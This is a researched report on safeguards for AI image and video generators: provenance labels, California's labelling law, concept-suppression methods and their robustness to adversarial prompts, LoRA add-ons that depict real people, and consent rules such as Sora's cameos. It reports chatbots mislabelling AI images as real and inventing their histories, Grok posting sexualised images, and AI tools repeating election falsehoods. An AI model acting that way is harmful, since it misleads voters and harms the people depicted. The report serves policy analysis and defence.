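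OpenAI now uses both C2PA and SynthID to label images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It says this makes provenance more resilient, and acknowledges that neither is enough alone. Using both makes sense because C2PA can carry a detailed record, while SynthID is harder to lose. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT Images 2.5 is realistic enough to make more convincing political deepfakes if safeguards fail, so labels matter more than they did for earlier models.

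Finding provenance data is strong evidence that an AI tool created or altered an image, but finding none proves very little. Suppose half of the suspicious election photos that people check are AI-made, and 60% of those have no readable data, either because the tool never added any or because someone removed it (both figures are invented). Real photos have no AI data either. The probability that a photo without data is AI-made is then

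(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375.

A negative result only lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated from 50% to about 38%, so anyone who treats it as proof that the image is genuine will often be wrong. A positive result can also mislead if someone only used an AI tool to brighten a genuine photo and the label doesn't describe the edit. A politician photographed doing something shameful could point to such a label and claim the whole picture is fake.

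### California's labelling law

Since 2 August 2026, the California AI Transparency Act has required providers to label AI-made images, video and audio. Compliance Week reports that California is the first state to enforce such rules. They apply to generators that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

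Every output needs a hidden label, which the law calls a "latent disclosure". The label must uniquely identify the content and give the tool's name, its version and the date. The provider must also give users the option of a visible label, and must run a free public detector that checks uploaded files or links for its own content.

The law doesn't require Google to restore the watermark that Gemini dropped, as long as users can choose to add a visible label. Someone making a fake has no reason to add one, so the law relies on hidden labels, which protect voters only if software reads them.

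A legislative analysis for the California State Assembly describes the wider plan as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently online. Displaying the labels could help most with election fakes, but it doesn't begin until 1 January 2027, two months after the midterms. From then on, large online platforms must look for provenance data and show users what they find, and sites that host generators may not knowingly offer ones that don't add hidden labels. From 2028, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires cameras and phones sold in the state to give users the option of labelling real photos.

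Compliance was poor at first. In August, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on 243 tests that the publication ran with the digital rights group WITNESS. The researchers examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. They found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Of the other six, only one had a detector that correctly identified all of the images from its own generator.

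The test took place in the law's first weeks, so some companies may have complied since. The EU's AI Act similarly required all providers that offer generators in the Union to make their output detectable in some way by 2 December, and the 82 companies that signed the relevant part of a code of practice agreed to build detectors.

The Californian penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court treated a missing detector as one violation a day, a full year would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a company the size of Meta. If it counted every unlabelled image, the total could be far higher. Only the state authorities can sue for these penalties, so a candidate who appears in an unlabelled fake can't sue the provider under this law.

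The rules may also change again. In August the state senate was considering SB 1000, a bill that would extend the law to generators of any size and drop the visible option. Covering small providers would close an obvious loophole. Dropping the visible option would barely weaken protection against forgers, but honest users would lose a convenient tool.

### Why chatbots miss the labels

Many people now check a suspicious picture by asking a chatbot about it, so the Brennan Center also tested how well this works. Most of the chatbots mistook AI-made election images for real ones, including images they had generated themselves. Norden recalls that some invented a history for an image, linking it to events or crediting it to a photographer.

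Tests by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact also support this. In February, it began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about current claims. Grok misidentified an AI image of a Jewish charity's burning ambulances as the real scene of an arson attack in London. This case was harder than an invented ballot raid because the attack had happened and only the image was fake.

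A company that labels its images should be able to recognise them, so these failures probably happen because the chatbot analyses what the picture shows and never runs the detector. A ballot-stuffing scene with correct lighting and readable text then looks like any other photo. This check becomes less reliable as image quality improves, but image quality wouldn't affect a chatbot that looked up the label.

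After the Californian law took effect, the Brennan Center repeated the test. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots still didn't check for the labels. Norden names Gemini as the one exception. It read the metadata, which improved its results, and it rightly told users to consult other sources when the metadata didn't settle the matter.

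Norden also points out that the law doesn't require one company's tools to read another's labels. A voter who shows ChatGPT a picture from Gemini may get no warning even though both companies have followed the rules. OpenAI's adoption of SynthID could reduce this problem, but only if ChatGPT also checks images for the watermark.

The harm from such gaps became clear just before the midterms. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods to people who asked. Even a perfect label would have helped those users only if the tools had checked the video before relying on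 its claims.

### A satirist, a teacher and a forger

A satirist who wants to mock claims of ballot fraud loses little under OpenAI's rule. Newspapers have printed political cartoons for centuries, and a drawing of a raccoon carrying off a ballot box is as funny as a photo. A few jokes depend on looking like real news footage, and a visible label would be better for those. Runway's approach works poorly for satire because the detail it removes is often the joke, and a refusal produces no image at all.

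A teacher explaining how election officials prevent double voting can use a cartoon, which may even be clearer than a realistic image. But a lesson on recognising deepfakes needs something that looks real, so a cartoon is nearly as useless as a refusal. ChatGPT's offer of a memo marked as fictional would suit this lesson well, since the class could study the forged letterhead and nobody could pass the printout off as genuine. An invisible watermark would offer less protection if a pupil photographed the screen and posted the picture, because few people who saw it would check for it.

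The forger wants a picture that strangers will believe, and each method adds a step to getting one. If the generator returns a cartoon, the forger can ask again, as Pearl did, or try another company's generator. The forger can restore a missing ballot with one edit and crop out a visible label. Hidden labels are harder to remove, but the forger may not need to remove them until platforms display them.

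A forger who is refused can also go to another generator, but the refusal gives them nothing to build on. Refusal is therefore much safer than delivering a nearly finished photo, as Runway did, but only slightly safer than delivering a cartoon, which supplies a composition but none of the realism. If ChatGPT reliably refused to turn its cartoons into photos, the cartoon rule would be almost as strict as refusal and much more useful to people who aren't forging anything.

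It's hard to say how much these images affect an election. By 26 October NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms, but EconoTimes notes that the count doesn't establish how many involved AI. The generator tests don't measure how many voters saw such images or changed their minds. A false claim can also spread without a picture, but a realistic picture adds apparent proof. For election scenes, a cartoon removes that apparent proof and hinders honest users less than a refusal would.

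## Suppressing concepts inside the model, and models whose weights are public

Concept suppression changes a generator's weights or its generation process so that it no longer produces a given kind of content. Refusals, output checks, rewriting and labels leave the generator unchanged. Concept suppression matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can delete the filters around it.

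Before training, developers can remove unwanted images from the training data. After training, they can retrain part of the model, usually the text encoder or the denoising network. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and steer each image away from unwanted content during generation.

### Data filtering and human anatomy

Filtering the training data keeps a generator from copying the removed images, but the generator may still combine safe parts into unsafe scenes. Friedrich and colleagues found this in experiments with a generator trained only on images that classifiers considered safe.

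Filtering may also remove useful knowledge. People often claim that Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 draw human bodies badly because their developer, Stability AI, filtered nudes out of the training data. There is little evidence for this, but it is plausible, since art students draw nudes to learn how bodies fit together, and a model might need them for the same reason.

*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten of the most downloaded Stable Diffusion models in June 2024. None refused any prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 was the safest, with 55% of its images free of harmful content, compared with 18% for the user-tuned Epic Realism. The models often got male anatomy wrong, and 12% of the male nudes had female genitals. Schneider and Hagendorff infer that the training data contained more female than male nudes.

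That is some evidence that gaps in the data cause errors in anatomy, but it doesn't support the specific claim. The test didn't include Stable Diffusion 2, and the pattern was clearest in Epic Realism and Dream Shaper, which users had built on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The test also measured errors in nudes, whereas the claim is about people in general.

General faithfulness doesn't seem to have suffered. In tests by Yousaf and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 79.1 on TIFA, compared with 76.3 for version 1.4. But the two versions differ in other ways, and TIFA rarely tests anatomical details such as whether an elbow bends the right way. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the nude images, then compare the clothed people each version generates.

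### Moving unsafe prompts to safe places

The denoiser draws whatever the prompt's embedding describes. If a developer retrains the text encoder so that "a naked man on a sofa" gets roughly the same embedding as "a man in a suit on a sofa", the denoiser will draw a man in a suit.

Let *T*₀ be the original encoder and *T*_θ the retrained one. For an unsafe prompt *p*ᵤ, its safe counterpart *p*ₛ and any harmless prompt *p*, the goals are

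*T*_θ(*p*ᵤ) → *T*₀(*p*ₛ) and *T*_θ(*p*) ≈ *T*₀(*p*).

Training usually enforces the goal for harmless prompts with a penalty on each one,

1 − (1/*B*) Σ cos(*T*_θ(*p*ᵢ), *T*₀(*p*ᵢ)),

where *B* is the number of harmless prompts. The penalty is zero if every harmless embedding still points in its original direction.

DES, a 2025 method that works roughly like this, seemed to have little downside by the usual measures. When Yousaf and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23, and CLIPScore slipped only from 26.5 to 25.5 (on a scale multiplied by 100). But TIFA, which measures how well images match the details of the prompt, fell from 76.3 to 71.6, a relative drop of 6.2%. Food prompts had the largest drop, from 84.1 to 71.1. CLIPScore was about the same for food as for everything else, so it did not reveal the problem.

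Suppressing nudity can unexpectedly spoil pictures of food. Yousaf and colleagues explain this by how the embeddings change as a group, which they measure in two ways.

Embedding spread is how far the embeddings of harmless prompts lie from their average:

*S* = (1/*B*) Σ ‖**z**ᵢ − **z̄**‖²,

where **z**ᵢ is the embedding of prompt *i*, scaled to length 1, and **z̄** is the mean. Dividing the spread after retraining by the spread before gives a ratio, and a ratio below 1 means that the prompts have crowded together.

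Neighbour overlap compares each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after retraining. If *N*₀ and *N*_θ are the two sets of neighbours, the overlap is

*J* = |*N*₀ ∩ *N*_θ| / |*N*₀ ∪ *N*_θ|.

If a prompt keeps four of its five neighbours, the two sets share four prompts out of six, so *J* = 0.67.

The penalty on each prompt can't prevent either kind of damage, because it never compares harmless prompts with each other. Suppose the embeddings of "two dogs" and "three dogs" are 20 degrees apart, and retraining moves each 8 degrees towards the other (invented angles). Each still has a cosine of 0.99 with its original, so the penalty is only 0.01. But the embeddings end up 4 degrees apart, and the spread of the pair falls by 96%. The unchanged denoiser then gets almost the same input for both prompts and is more likely to draw the wrong number of dogs.

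DES kept 80% of the spread overall but only 68% for food. Its neighbour overlap of 0.52 means a typical prompt kept roughly two-thirds of its neighbours. Across prompt categories, TIFA fell most where the spread or overlap shrank most (correlations of −0.86 and −0.90). These correlations don't explain why food moved more than other subjects.

### The repair and what it costs

Yousaf and colleagues also tried to prevent the crowding, which helps test whether it causes the errors, something correlations alone wouldn't show. Their method, SAGE, adds two penalties to DES. One applies whenever the spread falls below its original value, and the other when a prompt's similarities to its 15 nearest neighbours change.

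Restoring the old neighbourhoods is risky because some harmless prompts were originally close to nudity. SAGE therefore shifts the embeddings towards "nudity" during training and requires the neighbourhoods to stay intact despite the shift. Without this step, average attack success in a smaller test rose from 1.1% to 4.3%.

With both penalties, TIFA rose to 75.4, recovering about four-fifths of what DES had lost, and the score for food rose to 83.5. The spread penalty alone brought TIFA to 74.5. The neighbour penalty alone brought it to 76.0, but slightly more attacks succeeded. This is fairly good evidence that the crowding and reshuffling caused much of the damage.

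In the table, attack success is the share of prompts that led to nudity, averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts in I2P.

| Method | What it changes | TIFA | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | nothing | 76.3 | 67.6 |
| SAGE | text encoder | 75.4 | 1.2 |
| RECE | denoiser | 74.8 | 18.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | steering only | 73.9 | 59.8 |
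| DES | text encoder | 71.6 | 1.0 |
| STEREO | denoiser | 69.9 | 2.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 63.1 | 0.4 |
| MACE | denoiser | 62.6 | 7.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | text encoder | 60.1 | 38.1 |

Stronger suppression doesn't always reduce faithfulness more. Safe-CLIP did badly on both suppression and faithfulness, while SAGE lost less than one TIFA point and blocked nearly all the content it targeted. Developers who had relied on FID and CLIPScore would have had little reason to look for a better method than DES.

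Suppression lowers scores more on longer prompts. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, the original model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0 and DES 44.5, with GPT-4o as the scorer. DES lost about a fifth of the original score, and long prompts are common in professional work.

All of these generators date from 2022. SAGE did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7 and 12.2% of attacks succeeded. A rival method, AlignGuard, had a slightly higher TIFA score there (75.9), but 36.5% of attacks succeeded against it. SAGE also works only on systems whose developers suppress concepts by retraining the text encoder, and it is unclear how it would carry over to multimodal models.

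### Suppressing several harms at once

Most of these results cover only nudity, but providers usually want to suppress violence, hate and other content too. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, found that suppressing several categories at once can undo much of the protection.

They mainly studied Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers generation with a list of harmful words. At each denoising step, the software asks the model to predict the noise in the picture twice, once with no text and once with the harmful words as the prompt. The difference between the predictions,

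**g** = ε(**z**, harmful words) − ε(**z**, no text),

is a direction that leads towards harmful content, where **z** is the unfinished picture and ε is the predicted noise. The software pushes the picture the other way. With a long list of words, **g** becomes a blend of several directions, which can partly cancel out.

The researchers used 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones, and changed only the words that the software steered away from. The table gives the percentage of harmful images.

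| Words to avoid | Sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 | Violent prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 51.0 | 52.8 |
| Sexual | 3.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 40.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 50.2 | 34.6 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 18.2 | 13.6 |

Steering away from sexual content almost eliminated it in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but steering away from all harmful categories at once left nearly half of the images harmful. A provider that added categories to be thorough would have blocked much less nudity. The effect was smaller but still clear in Stable Diffusion 3.

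The evidence for the more surprising result, that avoiding hate increased sexual content, is weaker. The gap was five points on 500 prompts, which is close to what chance could produce. It nearly disappeared with a longer list of hateful words, and it didn't occur in Stable Diffusion 3.

To address this, Xiang and colleagues compute a separate direction for each category and, at every step, steer away only from the one closest to the direction in which the prompt is pushing the image. This cut the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8% on one broad set of prompts and from 12.7% to 10.2% on I2P. FID and CLIPScore barely changed, but neither had shown the damage caused by DES.

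Zhang and colleagues compared nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using their collection of clearly worded harmful prompts. Three steered generation, three edited the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. The fine-tuned models were generally better at suppressing several kinds of harm at once, but no method was best at everything. TRCE, a fine-tuning method, did well on pornography, while SPEED, which edits weights, did well on political figures. All nine struggled with copyrighted material, probably because cartoon characters have little in common visually, so suppressing one does little to suppress others.

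MACE gave some of the broadest protection but damaged image quality the most. Zhang and colleagues measured that damage with FID and CLIPScore, which probably understate it for all nine methods. MACE's loss of nearly 14 TIFA points in Yousaf and colleagues' test suggests the same.

Ordinary filters did very well by comparison. A combination of four, two for prompts and two for images, cut the average share of prompts that produced a risky image from 79.0% to 8.9%. This somewhat overstates how well filters work, since the researchers had built one of them, a keyword list, for these categories. A company running its own service can combine filters with suppression, so it doesn't need suppression to be perfect, but someone who downloads the model can leave the filters out.

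### Add-ons that depict particular people

Suppression isn't permanent in an open-weight model either, because users can train the model further. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. In a layer with 3,072 × 3,072 weights, a correction of rank 16 needs 2 × 3,072 × 16 = 98,304 numbers, about 1% as many. A user can therefore train an add-on quickly, share it as a small file and attach it to a model that thousands of others already have.

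An add-on can teach the model a style of watercolour, a body position or someone's face. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that about 20 photos, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory can be enough to make an add-on for a particular person. Add-ons therefore let users make images of private people with text-to-image models, much as photo uploads did with ChatGPT and Grok.

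The three researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted such variants on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By December 2024, users had uploaded 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which had about 14.9 million downloads. Four-fifths of these variants were LoRAs. Some of the people tagged as celebrities were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate set of about 2,000 variants that the researchers identified by hand, 96% depicted women.

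The count doesn't measure how many variants people used for sexual images. Only 14.5% had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. A neutral add-on for an actress's face also works with a model that someone else has tuned for pornography, so people can make sexual images with it even if the uploader didn't intend that. Still, some downloads must have been for fan art and jokes.

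Many people who want these tools don't make them themselves. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the "bounties" that Civitai users offer for work and found that most were for a LoRA. This kind of add-on lets a buyer make any number of pictures without having to request each one.

### After the bans

Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site then banned models designed to depict real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. The ban closed a large gap, because the earlier rules restricted pictures on the site but did not clearly restrict the models that made them.

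In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models that developers openly advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. About three-quarters were for sexual content, and 935 were for depicting real people.

The ban probably reduced the number of these models on Civitai, but the drop from 34,439 to 935 doesn't measure by how much, because the two studies counted different things. The Oxford team counted every model with a certain tag. Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords, such as "nudify", and kept only models whose descriptions clearly advertised a prohibited use. They also counted each version and each copy separately.

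Wang and colleagues found that many models appeared on CivArchive the day after Civitai tightened its rules. CivArchive has no published content policy and lists models with links to files stored elsewhere. Across all eight sites, 41% of the models had copies on other sites, and 12% were still available after a ban on the site where they started. The 12% is not the share of bans that failed, because the study could count few of the models that had disappeared everywhere.

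GPT-5, reading the models' descriptions, identified 1,105 models in the most serious category, sexual content involving minors. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier found none on Civitai or Hugging Face designed for photorealistic images of minors, and reported that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because the newer one covered more sites and its category isn't limited to photorealistic images. But even if only a fraction of the 1,105 can produce realistic abuse imagery, leaving those models online is a far worse failure than leaving up a few thousand celebrity models.

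Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models, already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents when Hawkins and colleagues checked its rules. In July 2026, however, AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site, and seven undressed a woman when plainly asked to. Only 3% of the tools it audited had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that the site also made it possible to generate nude images of minors.

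These tools run on Hugging Face's cloud service, so Hugging Face could require a filter for every image editor it runs. The usual excuse for open models, that nobody can add a filter to a file on a stranger's computer, doesn't apply here. ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests, so the technology to filter them exists.

The developer of an open model has fewer options once the weights are public. It can suppress nudity before release, as PixArt's developers apparently did, but users can train an add-on to bring it back. Suppression is still worth doing because it stops people who only download the model and type a prompt. The developer may lose users if the model then follows ordinary prompts less well, so the difference between DES and SAGE matters.

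### Do strict products only move misuse to open models?

Strict rules on hosted products can reduce abuse even though anyone whom ChatGPT refuses can download a model that won't refuse. If a rule prevents *N* abusive images on a hosted service, and people make a share *d* of them elsewhere, the net reduction is *N*(1 − *d*). Some people conclude that such rules are futile because of downloadable models, but that is true only if *d* is close to 1.

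Some displacement happens. Models moved to CivArchive within a day of a rule change. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that, as the legal consequences of sharing such images grow, some users are learning to make them in private. Wang and colleagues found two companies that offered 3,930 of the harmful models as online services, so users may need only an account, not a powerful computer.

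But the Grok episode is hard to reconcile with a *d* close to 1. By December 2025, open models had been available for more than three years, and tools for undressing people in photos were easy to find. If everyone who wanted such pictures had already been using those tools, a new button on X should have made little difference to the total. Instead, Grok's account posted millions of sexualised images in under two weeks. Some of the people who requested them may have switched from other tools, but probably most had not. Many seem to have joined in because a request took five words and everyone else was doing it, and they are unlikely to collect 20 photos and train an add-on.

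This is an inference from one case. A direct test would compare use of open tools just before and after a hosted service tightened its rules, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

The formula also counts images rather than the harm they do. A person who moves to an open model may make more explicit pictures, with no company to notice a pattern or report it to the police. But a picture kept on a hard drive isn't posted as a public reply to the woman it shows, as Grok's were. The people most likely to move are also the most determined, so strict rules probably prevent a larger share of casual abuse than of the worst abuse.

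Whether a refused user switches to an open model also depends on what they want to make. AI Forensics' test shows that open models are good enough for nudity, so a refusal from ChatGPT does little to stop a determined user. Judging by the GenOlympiad scores, open models are less faithful on images that require many correct details, such as a forged record or a technical diagram. Strict rules on the leading hosted products are therefore most useful against detailed forgeries and dangerous diagrams, at least until open models catch up.

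## Rules for depicting real people in images and video

A company that runs a generator has to decide whom users may depict as well as what they may show. It can't tell from the prompt or the finished picture whether the person agreed, whether the result is meant as satire, or whether it has news value. For example, a reconstruction of a trial that cameras couldn't film informs the public if the defendant said the quoted words, but defames the defendant if not.

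A satire label doesn't always resolve concerns about depicting a real person. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that somebody turned a photo of Zenia Stampe, Denmark's culture minister, into a video in which she seemed to speak. Stampe accepts that such a video may say "satire" at the end or appear on a satire page. She still found it invasive to see her face and body manipulated, and thinks viewers could mistake the figure for her.

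### Three rules from OpenAI

Providers can't determine these facts from the request, so they mostly rely on rules about who may appear. OpenAI tried three such rules in two years.

| Rule | Who is protected | Who must act | Legitimate uses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, 2023: no public figures | all public figures | nobody | satire, history lessons and commentary about anyone famous |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025: adult public figures allowed unless they opt out | public figures who opt out | the public figure | the same uses, but only for people who opt out |
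| Sora 2, September 2025: real people blocked unless they opt in | everyone who hasn't opted in | anyone willing to appear | satire and news reconstructions about anyone who hasn't agreed |

Under the March 2025 rule, OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of famous children, and its bans on erotic, hateful and other harmful content applied to everybody. The opt-out gave private people little protection.

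Many people never change a default, so the provider's choice of default matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that only one public figure in 100 contacts OpenAI about their likeness. An opt-out rule would leave the other 99 available to users, while an opt-in rule would make only that one available. An opt-out also applies to only one company, so a singer who wants to be excluded from every generator has to contact each provider, and some may not offer the choice.

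OpenAI justified dropping the DALL·E block by citing educational, historical, satirical and political uses. But when a politician opts out, users can't depict them for any of these purposes, and the people most eager to opt out may be the ones satirists most want to mock.

Opt-in makes the same problem worse, since a politician could approve the flattering videos and block the rest. Opt-in suits private people much better, because there is rarely any public interest in a realistic video of somebody's neighbour, and the neighbour shouldn't have to monitor AI companies to prevent one.

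A provider could use different rules for the two groups, perhaps allowing cartoons of public figures who haven't consented, much like OpenAI's later rule for election scenes. The Sora 2 launch rules ruled this out by excluding public figures from text-to-video generation altogether.

### How Sora's opt-in worked

The consent feature in the Sora app was called a cameo. At launch in late 2025, it worked roughly like this:

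1. The person made a short recording in the app, reading out numbers and turning their head. This was meant to show that a live person was present, and it gave the model the person's face and voice.
2. The person chose who could use the cameo: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone.
3. Someone with permission added the cameo to a prompt. OpenAI applied extra classifiers to videos of real people, to block non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.
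4. The person could see every video made with the cameo, including other users' unpublished drafts. They could delete videos and withdraw permission.

Soon after launch, OpenAI let people add written restrictions, such as a ban on political commentary. This improved on the original settings, which controlled who could use a face but hardly controlled what they did with it. A friend with permission could put the person in an embarrassing scene that broke none of OpenAI's rules, and the person would find out only once the draft existed. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes is stricter because it requires consent to the particular generation, though this requirement would be tedious for holiday jokes between friends.

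Withdrawal could stop new videos, but it couldn't remove copies already downloaded. OpenAI put a visible moving watermark on downloads, so later viewers could at least see where the video came from.

The provider has to keep out everyone who hasn't opted in, which is harder than checking the person who has. A real person's likeness can enter a video through an uploaded picture, a name in the prompt or a face that the model happens to generate.

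Uploads are the simplest to control because software can check for a person without identifying anyone. At launch OpenAI restricted uploaded images that showed a photorealistic person and blocked all video uploads. The classifier it had built for GPT-4o's image generator recognised 99% of the pictures with a photorealistic person in them, and about 90% of the pictures it flagged did contain one. An upload check with the same recall would miss about 1,000 of every 100,000 such pictures.

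A filter can look for famous names in a prompt, but users can describe a person or name a character the person played.

Faces in the finished video are the hardest. To recognise them, software has to compare each face with a stored gallery. If the gallery holds *N* people and the software wrongly matches an invented face to any one of them with probability *f*, the chance of at least one false match is about

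1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If *f* is one in a million, an invented face would trigger a false match about 1% of the time against a gallery of 10,000 celebrities, and 99.995% of the time against a gallery of 10 million people. These inputs are hypothetical, and the formula treats the comparisons as independent, but the example shows why a provider can plausibly screen for celebrities and can't do the same for the whole population. The larger gallery would also be a privacy problem in itself. In practice, private people depend mainly on the upload rule and on the model not having learned what they look like.

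### Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston

Despite OpenAI's restrictions, deepfakes of celebrities, political leaders and historical figures quickly filled the Sora app, according to Ubergizmo (2026). Some of the celebrity videos followed the rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for example, had let anyone use his cameo, and his face soon appeared throughout the app.

OpenAI's opt-in policy left a gap for historical figures, because dead people can't opt in and the company initially allowed users to depict them. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that some users made what OpenAI called "disrespectful depictions" of Martin Luther King Jr., and the company temporarily blocked videos of him. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) notes that OpenAI acted on videos of King and the children's television host Mister Rogers only after an outcry from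 family estates and an actors' union.

OpenAI then let representatives of recently deceased public figures request a block. This gave Sora an opt-in rule for the living and roughly an opt-out rule for the dead. Whether heirs should have this power is debatable. King's children have an obvious interest in not seeing their father humiliated, but an estate can also object to criticism, and a history teacher who wants to recreate a march for a class loses a useful tool.

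The dispute over Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, was about enforcement. Cranston was alive and hadn't opted in, so the launch rule should have excluded him, but his face and voice appeared in Sora videos anyway. In October 2025 OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The videos may have got through because users named Cranston's character instead of Cranston, which a list of actors' names wouldn't catch.

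OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters". Ubergizmo attributes the change to legal challenges. The main one was a trademark claim by Cameo, a company that sells personalised celebrity videos, so the new name didn't change anyone's rights over their face.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products, so the closure is weak evidence about whether opt-in consent can work. Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT, which left the most detailed of the three consent systems without a product.

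ChatGPT evidently continues to depict politicians in still images. NewsGuard's test with false claims about midterm candidates would have had very different results under the old DALL·E block.

### Google's rules

Google's published rules depend less on consent. Imagen's filter for photorealistic images of celebrities resembles the DALL·E 3 block, but it seems to allow caricature and does not protect private people.

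Google's limit on changing what people say in existing videos protects private people as well as famous ones, because the software doesn't need to recognise the speaker. Unlike Sora's cameos, neither rule lets people consent to being depicted.

### The NO FAKES Act and state laws

The NO FAKES Act, a US bill, would legally require consent for far more than sexual imagery. It would give every individual a new federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness, according to Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). People and companies would be liable for producing or distributing a replica without permission. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed hadn't licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

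Such a right would apply across companies, unlike an opt-out from ChatGPT, and a private person would have it without registering anywhere. They would still have to find the fake and enforce the right.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, after three earlier versions had stalled. But Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. On 30 September Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

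The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, also oppose the bill. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* summarises their fear of a "heckler's veto", in which someone who dislikes a lawful video gets it removed by complaining. NetChoice argues that platforms would have a financial incentive to remove too much.

That incentive is easy to see from the maximum penalty of $750,000. Suppose a parody earns a platform $100. If the platform risks the full penalty by keeping it, keeping it pays only when the chance of being penalised is below

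100/750,000 ≈ 0.00013,

or about one in 7,500. The $100 is invented, and most penalties would presumably be far below the maximum, but a platform gains so little from any one video that removal would often still be the safer choice.

The objection seems right about satire but less persuasive for a fake advertisement that uses a doctor's face. Fast removal is also easier to defend for non-consensual intimate imagery, where moderators seldom have to weigh political commentary against the harm. A broader right needs exceptions that a moderator can apply in minutes. Earlier versions of the bill had exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody, but neither the prompt nor the picture is enough to determine whether one of them applies.

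For now, Americans rely mostly on state law. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their name or likeness. This helps an actor whose face appears in an advertisement more than a teacher whose pupils share a humiliating video for free. Tennessee updated its law in 2024 to cover AI imitations of voices, and since 2025 California has restricted digital replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings.

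By contrast, a New York law that took effect in June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. The law covers invented people, so it does little for someone whose own face has been copied. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), it is unsettled how the federal bill would interact with state laws.

### Denmark's bill

Denmark is trying to protect faces and voices through copyright law. Its government had planned for a law to take effect on 1 July 2026 but missed that date. On 8 October, Stampe introduced a new bill that would prohibit sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, and would separately protect artists' performances. Stampe hopes it will take effect at the new year. Cyprus's parliament already created a comparable right against deepfake imitations in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age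 of Synthetic Doubles*.

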